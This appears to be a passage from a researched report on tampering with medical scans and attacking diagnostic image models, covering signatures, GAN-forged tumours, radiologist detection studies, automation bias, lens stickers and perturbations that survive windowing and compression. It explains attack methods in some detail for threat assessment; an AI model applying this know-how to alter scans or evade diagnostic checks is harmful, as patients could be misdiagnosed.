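A hash can reveal that someone altered a scan while it sat in the archive, which encryption can't do. A hash is a short number of fixed length, such as 256 bits, computed from a file of any size. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the number. A CT scan of the lungs can contain more than 157 million values, and altering one of them by a single unit would give a different hash.

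Hashes are well suited to catching adversarial examples because they make the faintest perturbation as easy to detect as a painted-in tumour. A radiologist may miss a change of one grey level, and a detection program may fail against an attacker who designed the perturbation to evade it.

If a hospital stores a plain hash beside the image, an intruder can alter the scan, calculate the new hash and replace the old one. The hospital can prevent this by keeping the hashes on a separate system that the intruder can't reach, or by using a digital signature.

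To sign images digitally, the scanner uses a private key, a secret number that never leaves the machine. It calculates the hash of the image and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which is sent with the file. Any other machine can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits the image. An intruder who alters the scan can calculate the new hash but can't sign it without the private key.

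The DICOM standard includes a format for digital signatures. Each signature lists the fields it covers, so a hospital can leave out those that staff may need to correct, such as the patient's name. An attacker can still tamper with the fields left out, for example by hiding an instruction in a free-text tag.

It is hard to tell how widely hospitals use signatures. Searches for exposed servers can't settle this because they record only the server's response, not the contents of its files. The available evidence suggests that use has been low. In an older AuntMinnie article, *Cybersecurity remains a problem in radiology*, Oleg Pianykh of Massachusetts General Hospital explains that security was added to the DICOM standard long after hospitals had installed DICOM equipment. PACS vendors could still state that a product followed none of the standard's security profiles and that they expected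 the hospital to provide a secure environment. Pianykh called that "a very dangerous assumption", since many small facilities did not know that they were responsible for security.

Signing images at the scanner helps only if the PACS, the viewer and the AI server check the signatures. These systems also need a policy for unsigned images, because old scanners and outside clinics will keep sending them, and a hospital can't refuse to look at the brain scan of a patient who may be having a stroke. But if the systems accept unsigned images without a warning, an intruder can avoid the check by removing the signature from an altered image.

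### Changes made before the signature

A signature proves that a file has not changed since the scanner signed it, but not that the image was accurate to begin with. If malware on the scanner's workstation alters the image before it is signed, the workstation will sign the altered version, and every later check will succeed. The checks will also succeed if the reconstruction software is faulty or if someone puts an adversarial patch in front of the lens. Scott Charmoli's X-rays of teeth he had broken would also have carried valid signatures.

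Signing the data earlier, at the detector, would protect the raw measurements from malware on the workstation. But the radiologist and the model both need the reconstructed image, which is a new file, so the reconstruction software would also have to be trustworthy and sign its output.

Something similar happens at the other end. The AI server has to crop and rescale the image before the network can use it, and the signature no longer fits the result. The server can check the file when it arrives, but the signature can't reveal a change to the tensor, the weights or the diagnosis after that. The table assumes that the hospital encrypts every link and that every machine checks what it receives:

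| Where someone makes the change | TLS | Hash kept on a separate system | Scanner's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene, or the workstation before signing | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Link from scanner to router or PACS | Prevents it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Router or PACS archive | No protection | Detects it | Detects it |
| Disc from an outside clinic | No protection | Detects it only if the clinic shares its hashes | Detects it if the hospital has the clinic's public key |
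| AI server, after it has checked the file | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Link carrying the result to the viewer | Prevents it | No protection | No protection |

A hospital that took all these measures would push anyone who wanted to alter its scans towards attacking the scanner or the AI server, which are both easier to guard than a whole network. The measures would protect it less against clinicians who operate the scanner. A signature would give an insurer almost no protection against a dishonest dentist whose own equipment produced it.

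## Would a radiologist notice a manipulated scan?

Someone who can alter stored scans can add a faint perturbation that makes a model give the wrong answer while the image still shows the patient's true condition. Tampering with the content of the scan, such as adding or erasing a tumour, can mislead the radiologist as well as the model.

The better choice of attack depends on how the hospital uses the model. If the model decides alone, as in some eye-screening devices, a perturbation is enough to change the diagnosis. If the model sorts the reading list, a perturbation can delay the reading of a scan, but a radiologist will eventually see it. If the model only advises, a perturbation changes the diagnosis only when the radiologist trusts the advice over the image. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that experts may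 easily catch such attacks because the model's answer doesn't match the image.

Tampering avoids this problem, and it works even in a hospital that has no AI, but it requires a convincing forgery.

### How CT-GAN adds and removes tumours

Mirsky and colleagues based CT-GAN on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that compete during training. The generator produces fake images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" refers here to this contest, not to an attack on a diagnostic model.

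A whole CT scan is too large for the generator, so the program works on a small cube of tissue. It cuts out the cube and blanks the middle. The generator then fills the gap to fit the surrounding anatomy, so a fake tumour can attach to nearby tissue as a real one would. Finally, the program adds noise to match the grain of the scan and pastes the cube back.

The team trained one generator to fill any gap with a large nodule. Its training data came from 169 lung nodules between 10 and 16 mm across, which the team flipped, shifted and rotated to make more than 11,000 examples. A second generator, trained on harmless nodules under 3 mm, fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy. All the training scans came from a free public collection, and each GAN took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

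### What three radiologists saw

Mirsky and colleagues tested the forgeries on three radiologists, who had two, five and seven years of experience. Each read 100 lung scans, 70 tampered and 30 authentic.

For the first 80 scans, the radiologists didn't know about the tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with injected tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. They made only one wrong diagnosis in 60 readings of authentic scans, so careless reading doesn't explain the errors. They thought a third of the injected cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. When the team asked whether anything had looked abnormal, one radiologist mentioned some noise near a removed tumour, and the others mentioned nothing.

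The team then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the injections (9 of 15 readings) and 87% of the removals (13 of 15). These percentages are imprecise because there were only five scans of each kind. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several fakes, which suggests that training could help. But the radiologists also labelled some authentic scans as fake.

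Mirsky and colleagues report that a cancer-screening model that won a $1 million competition in 2017 misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with. Their detailed results are slightly less extreme: the model still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours had been removed from the scans, and the radiologists missed 90% of removals instead of 94%.

The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, pasting real tumours from other patients into ten healthy scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten, but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways, and their grain did not match the rest of the scan. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this result with CT-GAN's near-perfect success, but this radiologist knew that some scans were fake, so the fairer comparison is with CT-GAN's 60% success rate after radiologists were warned.

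### Can radiologists learn to spot fakes?

Zhou and colleagues used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from those of women with breast cancer. They altered 363 images that a diagnostic model had classified correctly, and the model changed its answer on 69.1% of them. It did so on 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer inserted.

Five breast radiologists then looked at a set of mammograms, half real and half altered, and judged whether each was real. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Next, they studied 100 altered images, each beside the original and a picture of the differences, and repeated the test with new images.

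| Radiologist's experience | Altered images recognised, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%; 30% | 94%; 85% |
| 13 years | 51%; 65% | 65%; 49% |
| 12 years | 35%; 51% | 100%; 97% |
| 7 years | 71%; 70% | 94%; 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%; 27% | 61%; 65% |

The radiologist with 13 years of experience recognised more altered images after training but also mistook more real ones for fakes, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 58% to 57%, only slightly better than guessing. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved overall, from 67% to 75%.

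Unlike in clinical work, the radiologists in the study were looking for fakes and did not have to make a diagnosis, so they might notice fewer in ordinary work. The researchers had also shrunk the images, partly because GANs were unstable at high resolution. An attacker in 2021 would have had to produce a larger forgery that looked right at full size.

### X-rays from general-purpose image generators

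By 2026, an attacker could make a plausible X-ray without training a network. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists in six countries. Half of the 264 images were authentic, and the rest came from ChatGPT or RoentGen, an open chest X-ray generator developed at Stanford.

The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the images in the ChatGPT set without knowing the study's purpose. Only seven of the 17 realised that some were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75% on the ChatGPT set and 70% on the RoentGen set. As in the mammography study, more experienced radiologists were no better at it.

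JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the radiologists identified the clinical findings with about 92% accuracy on both real and fake X-rays. The lead researcher, Mickael Tordjman, said fakes often look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones and symmetrical lungs. Better generators may remove those clues.

These X-rays showed patients who didn't exist. An attacker who wants to change a particular patient's diagnosis would more likely start from that patient's image. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* by asking image generators from OpenAI and Google to add a disease, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, to real, normal chest X-rays. Four radiologists recognised 34% of the altered X-rays as synthetic, compared with 56% of X-rays that the same generators made from a written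 description alone.

The radiologists also called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic, which would matter much more in a hospital. If 10 of every 100,000 X-rays there were fakes of this kind, radiologists would flag three or four of the fakes and about 7,600 real X-rays at the same rates. In practice they would probably be less suspicious than in the experiment, where 80% of the images were synthetic, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer fakes.

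### Diffusion attacks that leave the diagnosis visible

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* instead aims to fool the diagnostic model without changing a clinician's diagnosis. The attack adds noise to a compressed version of a real X-ray, then reconstructs the X-ray with a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to recover images from noise. A short text prompt guides the reconstruction. The attack uses the diagnostic model's gradients to adjust the prompt's numerical representation until the reconstructed X-ray causes a wrong answer. Because it needs those gradients, it is a white-box attack, even though it never edits pixels directly.

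The attack cut the AUC of one network, a DenseNet, from 0.79 to 0.39 for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and from 0.83 to 0.49 for many diseases at once. A clinician gave the same interpretation before and after the attack for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the multi-disease images. In the other 26.2%, the generator had changed what the image appeared to show, so those images are closer to content tampering than to adversarial examples. The researchers call this clinical check an initial assessment and recommend repeating it with several radiologists.

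They also report that their attack is stronger than PGD and leaves fewer visible traces. That comparison is less convincing because their PGD attack barely affected one of the three networks, a ResNet, whose AUC for atelectasis fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. In the 2018 experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, white-box PGD reduced another ResNet's AUC to zero, so the newer study may have used a weak form of PGD.

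### Will the radiologist overrule the model?

When the disease is still visible, a radiologist can correct the model's mistake. Hospitals often rely on this "human in the loop" safeguard, but it can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that closely resembles a successful perturbation attack, since the images were genuine and only the advice was false. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

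Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied false alarms from a commercial product that looks for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated the places it wrongly flagged as definitely normal 63% of the time without the software, but only 23% of the time with it. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change. The study had only nine readers and 20 cases, and the readers were told to look at the AI's findings first, which may have strengthened the effect.

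An attacker can exploit this trust to hide disease too. Many readers in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the software was optimised to catch aneurysms, and worried little about any it might miss. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which wrong computer prompts caused readers to miss cancers they had found unaided.

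Evidence from routine care is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a large US health system. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results. They rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned when the software was right or become less critical of it. Radiologists would also often agree with an accurate model, so high agreement doesn't show how they would respond to an error caused by an attacker.

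Other studies found more scepticism of AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked an initial assessment made by either an AI or a person. When the initial assessment was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that assessment. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to find bleeding in the brain. Only two said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression.

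People can misjudge how much a computer influences them, so the survey is weaker evidence than the experiments. But the survey question was about a conflict with an impression the radiologist had already formed, whereas Kim and colleagues' readers saw the AI's findings first. Hospitals could try asking radiologists to record their own impression before the AI's result appears. This would take up some of the time the software saves, and it wouldn't help against a convincing forgery.

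### Errors that happen before anyone looks

A triage model can delay a scan before a radiologist can overrule it. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) report in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* that the FDA has cleared more than 87 triage devices. In the workflows they model, radiologists read scans flagged by the AI before the rest. An attacker who hides an urgent finding from the model therefore puts that scan behind every flagged one.

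Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, simulated the effect of triage with data from a German university hospital. Their model ranked chest X-rays by urgency, with a collapsed lung at the top. The times below are in minutes, from the X-ray to the finished report:

| Reading order | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
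|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80 | 890 | 80 |
| AI ranking | 36 | 1,178 | 114 |
| AI ranking with a maximum wait | 39 | 979 | 114 |
| Ranking by a perfect AI | 30 | 320 | 132 |

The AI ranking more than halved the average wait for X-rays showing a collapsed lung. But the model missed 18% of these cases, and some went to the end of the list, which lengthened the longest wait to almost 20 hours. The results of Baltruschat and colleagues, who did not simulate an attack, suggest that if an attacker made a collapsed lung look normal to the model, the X-ray would wait with the normal ones, for an average of about two hours instead of 36 minutes. The radiologist would then find the collapsed lung and might reasonably assume that the model had made an ordinary error.

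The maximum-wait rule moves any X-ray to the front once it has waited too long, whether an attack or an ordinary mistake caused the delay. It added only three minutes to the average time for a collapsed lung. To prevent a two-hour delay, however, the hospital would have to set the limit much lower, which would undo some of the benefit of ranking.

A hospital can also choose software that raises an alert without changing the order of the reading list. An attacker could then suppress the alert but not move the scan down the list. However, care would be slower for everyone else. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, while alerts alone cut them by 7.6%. The system Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied is a compromise that moves positive scans to the top and leaves negative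 ones where they were, though a negative scan still loses time whenever a positive one overtakes it.

Attackers could also cause false alarms on healthy patients' scans to delay urgent ones. Baltruschat and colleagues' simulation suggests that if the model flagged almost every scan, patients would wait about as long as they would without the AI's ranking.

### Earlier scans and other evidence

Radiologists in a hospital usually have more information than a single image. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier scans and clinical notes can expose an image substituted for the patient's own. The substitute might lack an old fracture or show an organ the patient has had removed. An edited version of the patient's own scan is harder to catch this way because most of it still shows the patient's real anatomy.

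Side-by-side comparison did help in Wang and colleagues' study. Each radiologist looked again at the edited X-rays they had missed, this time with a real X-ray beside each one. The radiologists picked out 79% of the fakes from OpenAI's generator and 84% of those from Google's. But they knew one of the two images was fake, so guessing would have scored 50%. The real X-ray also came from a different patient, so the study didn't measure how much the patient's own earlier scans would help.

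Earlier scans are probably most useful for detecting the removal of a known tumour. If last year's scan shows a 12 mm nodule and this year's shows none, a radiologist has reason to ask why. An intruder who controls the archive might also erase the tumour from the old scan, though the hospital could detect this by checking the scan against a hash stored elsewhere. Earlier scans may not help at all with a new tumour, since a healthy lung last year is consistent with both a fake tumour today and a real one that an attacker has erased.

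Later tests are more likely to expose an added tumour than a removed one. A suspected cancer usually leads to more scans or a biopsy, and a biopsy of a tumour that doesn't exist should find no cancer. By then the patient may have suffered weeks of fear and an unnecessary procedure, which could be all the attacker wanted. Repeat scans on the same compromised system are a weaker check, because Mirsky and colleagues found they could make a fake nodule appear to grow from one scan to the next.

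If an attacker erases a tumour from a scan, doctors may order no further tests. Symptoms might prompt them to look again. For example, a patient with chest pain and low oxygen would worry them even if the scan showed no clot. But people who attend cancer screening usually have no symptoms, and at a first screening there may be no earlier scan to compare. The cancer could then be missed until the next screening appointment.

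## Do attacks survive image capture and processing?

Patients and scanner operators often can't modify stored scans, but they can influence what the camera or scanner records. Such changes have to work despite imprecise capture, because the phone's angle and the lighting will not exactly match the attacker's plan. A perturbation added to a stored file avoids that difficulty, but it still goes through rounding, brightness adjustment, resizing and sometimes compression before it reaches the network. Standard PGD tests leave out all these steps.

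### Marks on the skin and stickers on the lens

Skin cancer apps are the easiest target for a patient, who controls both the skin and the phone. Kügler and colleagues attacked skin classifiers by drawing dots and lines on the skin with a pen or acrylic paint (described in Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022, *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*). A doctor would see the marks in the photograph, but no doctor checks it when an app works alone.

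Oda and Takemoto (2025), in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, tested a less obvious method on three publicly available apps. They printed 25 translucent coloured dots on clear film and stuck the film over a tablet's camera lens, where it looks like a protective cover and affects every photograph. They had no access to the apps' networks, so they designed the dots using surrogate models trained on 7,000 public skin images. They tested the attack by pointing the tablet at pictures of lesions on a monitor, not at patients.

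The table shows the share of images that each app misread, using the sticker designed on a ResNet-18:

| App | Melanomas, bare lens | Melanomas, sticker | Moles, bare lens | Moles, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 33% | 83% | 8% | 6% |
| SkiniveMD | 60% | 85% | 25% | 25% |
| Blemish Types | 15% | 60% | 15% | 10% |

The apps made many mistakes without any attack, so it is fairest to count only the melanomas that each app classified correctly through a bare lens. The sticker made DermoApp misclassify 51 of 67 of these, SkiniveMD 7 of 8 and Blemish Types 9 of 17. The physical tests did not include a sticker with random dots for comparison, so some of these errors might come from putting any tinted film over the lens. In the team's digital tests, however, random dots hardly raised the error rate.

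The sticker hid cancers but caused almost no false positives. In the digital tests, the dots pushed most images towards the class "vascular lesion". If the dots had a similar effect on DermoApp, which answers only "melanoma" or "not melanoma", the app would label melanomas "not melanoma" and still classify moles correctly. A patient who wanted a clean result could use such a sticker, but a doctor who wanted to justify unnecessary surgery would need a different pattern.

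### Designing a pattern for imprecise capture

An ordinary adversarial example may stop working when someone prints it and photographs it from a slightly different angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a way round this called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a set T of changes that the image is likely to undergo, such as rotation, blur or dimmer light, and looks for a perturbation δ that works on average across all of them:

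maximise over δ: E_{t∼T} [L(θ, t(x + δ), y)]

Here t is one randomly chosen transformation, L is the model's loss and E is the average. At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, applies each to the altered image, calculates the gradient through each one and averages the results. A pattern that works at only one angle produces a low average loss, so the search moves away from it. The change to the image usually has to be larger or more visible, because one pattern must work under many conditions. The researchers used this method to make solid objects that fooled classifiers from a wide range of viewpoints.

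Oda and Takemoto applied a simpler version of the idea. They viewed real stickers through a camera to estimate the transparency and edge softness of each dot. They fixed those values, then optimised the dots' positions and colours over the whole training set. This produced a universal perturbation that the camera could reproduce.

### Retinal cameras and photographed X-rays

Finlayson and colleagues imagined a patch on the lens of a retinal camera, but they tested their patches only on image files. A patch on a real lens would probably be out of focus and appear as a coloured blur, so the digital result may not carry over to a real camera.

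The closest published match found in web searches is *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (2020), which imitates uneven exposure. The attack blends brighter and darker versions of one retinal photograph, adjusting the blend at each point until the model gives the wrong grade. The altered images also fooled models other than the one used to make them. But the experiments used edited versions of existing photographs. A camera operator can turn the flash up or down for the whole picture, but projecting a calculated pattern of light and shade onto a retina would be much harder.

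X-rays sometimes reach a model through a phone camera too. *CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinicians in many places photograph X-rays and share them over WhatsApp. In *CheXpedition* (2020), chest X-ray models had an average AUC of 0.916 on such photographs and 0.924 on the originals. *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) found larger differences between models. Several of the eight tested got worse on photographs, though some still matched radiologists.

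None of these three studies tested an attack. Phone photographs keep enough detail for a diagnosis, so a visible alteration to the film or screen would probably survive too. A change of one or two grey levels is much less likely to survive the camera's blur, glare and compression unless the attacker has optimised it to do so.

### Changing an ultrasound scanner's settings

An ultrasound operator can alter an image by changing the scanner's settings, without adding anything to the scene. Software turns the recorded echoes into a picture. It brightens echoes from deeper tissue, which have weakened on the way, then compresses a wide range of echo strengths into 256 grey levels. The settings for both steps affect every pixel.

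Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, attacked a liver model through three of these settings. They raised and lowered each setting slightly, measured how the model's score changed, and then adjusted the setting in the direction that pushed the score toward the wrong answer. The model had classified 27 of 33 patients correctly, and the attack reversed 13 of those 27 results. In one successful case, the attack raised the compensation for depth from 0.9 to 1.05 decibels per centimetre per megahertz and moved the thresholds for black and white by 1.5 decibels or less.

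This attack needs no gradients and few queries. With the step sizes that Byra and colleagues chose, the search would reach its limits after about 60 trial images if it never backtracked. But they had recorded the raw echoes, so they could repeatedly rebuild the same image with new settings. An operator at the bedside would get a slightly different image each time and would also need to see the model's score.

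The network's training images from this scanner were all taken at one combination of settings. Byra and colleagues expect training on varied settings to make it more robust. They did not test random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how many of the 13 errors an operator could have caused by accident.

### Perturbing raw MRI and CT data

An attacker could also interfere with the raw measurements used to reconstruct an image. In MRI, these measurements are called k-space data and record the strength of different spatial frequencies in the body. In CT, they form a sinogram. To save time or reduce radiation, scanners often take fewer measurements than an exact picture requires. Many different images then fit the same data, and the reconstruction method determines which one is produced.

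Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six neural networks that make this choice. If x is the true image, A the scanner's measuring process and f the network, the reconstruction is f(Ax). They searched for a small change r to the image that caused a large change in the reconstruction:

‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖ is large while ‖r‖ is small

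Almost invisible changes produced serious artefacts. A clinician would reject an image with the most obvious artefacts, but some of the smallest perturbations produced plausible false structures, which are more dangerous. The team also added small letters and card symbols to the original images, as stand-ins for a small tumour, to see whether they appeared in the reconstruction. One CT network lost all of them, although it had been trained only on pictures of ellipses. Of the five networks that could accept extra measurements, three produced worse images when given more.

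Antun and colleagues found that perturbations designed to fool the networks did not harm classical reconstruction, which relies on explicit mathematical rules. But *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) attacked two classical methods directly and found large instabilities there too. According to Buğday, Saeys and Peck's *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), Darestani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021).

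Genzel, Macdonald and März disputed that the networks were unstable. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020), they found them fairly resistant to adversarial noise, with little change in the areas that matter for diagnosis. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022), Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues suspected that the networks had seemed resistant because the attacks targeted the whole image. When they aimed the same amount of noise at damaging a marked area of a knee scan, that area changed much more. One knee had a mild ligament sprain. In an assessment made with a senior radiologist, the attacked scan could pass for an acute injury when reconstructed by one network and an old tear when reconstructed by another.

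Morshuis and colleagues also rotated the scans by up to 5 degrees, as if the patient had lain slightly differently. The worst angle blurred a ligament, though rotation generally did less damage than adversarial noise. The researchers found that angle by trying many rotations of the finished scan, so a patient could not choose it on purpose but could lie that way by chance. The adversarial noise was about as strong as the thermal noise in every MRI scan, but random noise is very unlikely to have the same harmful pattern.

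For CT, whether an attack survives image reconstruction depends on the attacker's goal. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) perturbed sinograms by up to 1% of their range to degrade the whole image. Image quality fell from 35.7 to 9.5 decibels for the network that performed best without an attack, but only from 31.6 to 25.2 for a classical method. A drop of 10 decibels means ten times as much squared error. When they instead tried to change the appearance of a single lung nodule, they nearly always succeeded against both kinds of method. A classifier, not a radiologist, judged whether the nodule had changed from benign to malignant or the reverse.

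The altered nodules fitted the original measurements almost as well as the unaltered ones. Part of the weakness therefore comes from having too few measurements, and a better network can't fully remove it. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) combines a network with classical methods and reports good resistance to attacks, but this combination doesn't supply the missing measurements either.

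Researchers still disagree about whether neural networks for MRI reconstruction are more sensitive than classical methods to worst-case perturbations. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, found no conclusive evidence that they are, and Buğday and colleagues also see no consensus. Buğday and colleagues' attack made two MRI networks draw a short white line that was not in the scan, and standard measures of image quality could not reliably reveal it. The attack may have been less precise than intended, because for one network the average similarity between brain images before and after the attack was only 0.68, where 1 means identical, and a short line would not explain so large a difference.

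For a hospital, these results are more relevant to reliability than to crime. An attacker would have to control the scanner's software and know the reconstruction method to perturb raw data, and anyone with that much control could edit the finished image instead.

### Who could do this, and why signatures don't help

| Images | What someone could change | Who could do it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
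| Skin photographs | The skin or the lens | Patient or operator | Real apps, with lesions on a monitor |
| Retinal photographs | The lens or exposure | Operator | Edited image files |
| Photographs of X-rays | The film, screen or phone lens | Whoever takes the photograph | Ordinary photographs, without an attack |
| Ultrasound | Scanner settings | Operator | Pictures rebuilt from recorded echoes |
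| MRI and CT | Raw measurements | Someone who controls the scanner's software | Recorded or simulated measurements |

A signature made at capture would be valid in all these cases, because the device signs the image after the change. A phone photograph of an X-ray is a new file, so a signature on the original doesn't cover it.

Checking the equipment would be more useful. Oda and Takemoto suggest, among other measures, comparing photographs taken from several angles. That might expose a mark on the skin, but a lens sticker moves with the camera and affects every photograph alike. Photographing a plain white card, or repeating the photograph with a second device, would be a better test for stickers.

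Some methods of protecting images could themselves make models less accurate. A digital watermark hides a message in an image's pixels so that software can later confirm where the image came from. Apostolidis and Papakostas hid messages of 100 to 1,000 bits in CT scans and found that the accuracy of models that detect Covid-19 fell by almost half. Even the faintest watermark lowered one network's accuracy by 12.2%. These are worst-case figures, taken from the most damaging position for each watermark. DICOM signatures avoid this problem because they are stored in separate fields and don't change the pixels.

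### What rounding and windowing remove

CT images record how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. No screen can usefully show the whole scale at once, so software selects a range called a window and spreads it from black to white. Many models receive windowed images too. A perturbation budget expressed as a fraction of the model's input therefore corresponds to different physical changes in different windows:

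change in Hounsfield units = ε × width of the window

A typical lung window is 1,500 units wide, and a typical brain window is only 80. CT files commonly store whole units, so the smallest change they can hold is one unit.

| Budget ε | Lung window | Brain window | Brain change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 5.9 units | 0.31 units | 0 |
| 2/255 | 11.8 units | 0.63 units | 1 |
| 4/255 | 23.5 units | 1.25 units | 1 |

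Even the 0.3/255 limit that Ma and colleagues tested on chest X-rays would allow a change of nearly 1.8 Hounsfield units in the lung window, so some of the perturbation would survive in the file. A perturbation of 1/255 in the brain window disappears completely when the software rounds the values.

On the brain scan, a budget of 2/255 allows a change of only 0.63 Hounsfield units. Rounding turns that into a whole unit, which equals 3.2/255 and exceeds the budget, so an attacker who kept strictly to 2/255 could not alter the stored scan at all. But real attackers have no reason to keep to a researcher's budget. They could change each pixel by one or two units, which would be very hard to see. Rounding therefore makes some laboratory results meaningless for stored CT scans without protecting those scans. A more realistic test would set the budget in whole Hounsfield units.

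Windowing also discards any change outside the selected range. If a lung window runs from −1,350 to 150 units, bone at 700 appears pure white, and raising or lowering its value by 12 leaves it white. An attacker who edits the file can influence the model only through tissue inside the window.

The radiologist's display window also affects how visible a perturbation is. A change of 11.8 Hounsfield units is 2/255 of a lung window but 7.5/255 of a soft-tissue window 400 units wide. A perturbation that is invisible in the lung window might become faintly visible when the radiologist switches to the soft-tissue window.

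### Resizing and compression

Shrinking an image usually weakens a perturbation made at full size. Suppose software reduces a 512 × 512 CT slice to 256 × 256 by averaging each block of four pixels. If an attacker has raised or lowered each pixel by ε at random, the changes partly cancel and the typical result is ε/2. If all four pixels were changed in the same direction, the full ε survives. Broad, smooth patterns such as the dots on a lens sticker therefore withstand resizing much better than fine noise. Paul and colleagues' faint lettering also worked less well when resizing made the letters too small.

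JPEG compression also removes fine detail. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. *Shield* (2018) explains that adversarial attacks tend to add fine patterns, which compression can discard. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), compression often restored the right answer after a small FGSM perturbation but failed as the perturbation grew. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that JPEG2000, a later format that DICOM also supports, restored more accuracy than JPEG, especially at high compression.

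Those compression experiments used everyday photographs, so they are only a rough guide to medical images. Hospitals can also compress images losslessly, which preserves every pixel value and therefore any perturbation. The sticker experiment is better evidence that an attack on medical images can survive real processing, because the altered photographs went through a camera and whatever resizing the apps performed.

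Stronger compression would remove more of an attack but could also remove details that the model needs. Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, used this loss of detail as an attack. They described each chest X-ray as a sum of mathematical patterns, from coarse to fine, and rebuilt it without the finest ones. A DenseNet-201's accuracy fell from 82.74% when they kept patterns up to order 80 to 53.97% when they kept only those up to order 40. The order-80 images still scored 91% on a standard measure of similarity to the originals. A hospital that compressed its images heavily to block attacks might reduce its model's accuracy in a similar way.

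### Why processing is not a defence

A perturbation that disappears during processing was usually designed for a model without that processing. An attacker who knows the steps can include them in the calculation. If g is the combined windowing, resizing and compression, the attacker maximises L(θ, g(x + δ), y) instead of L(θ, x + δ, y), which favours perturbations that survive. An attacker who doesn't know the exact settings can use expectation over transformation to cover a range of them. Rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can use a smooth approximation during the search and check the rounded result afterwards.

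*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites work by Shin and Song that produced adversarial examples able to survive JPEG compression. It also describes a tradeoff in using JPEG as a defence: light compression leaves too much of the perturbation, and heavy compression makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. *Shield* chooses the compression quality at random for each block to make attacks harder, but expectation over transformation can handle a random choice from a known list.

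An attacker who can query the finished product doesn't need to know its image-processing steps. In their search, Byra and colleagues scored each ultrasound setting by the model's output after the software had resized the image to 299 × 299 pixels. Changes that resizing removed had no effect on the score, so the search did not favor them.

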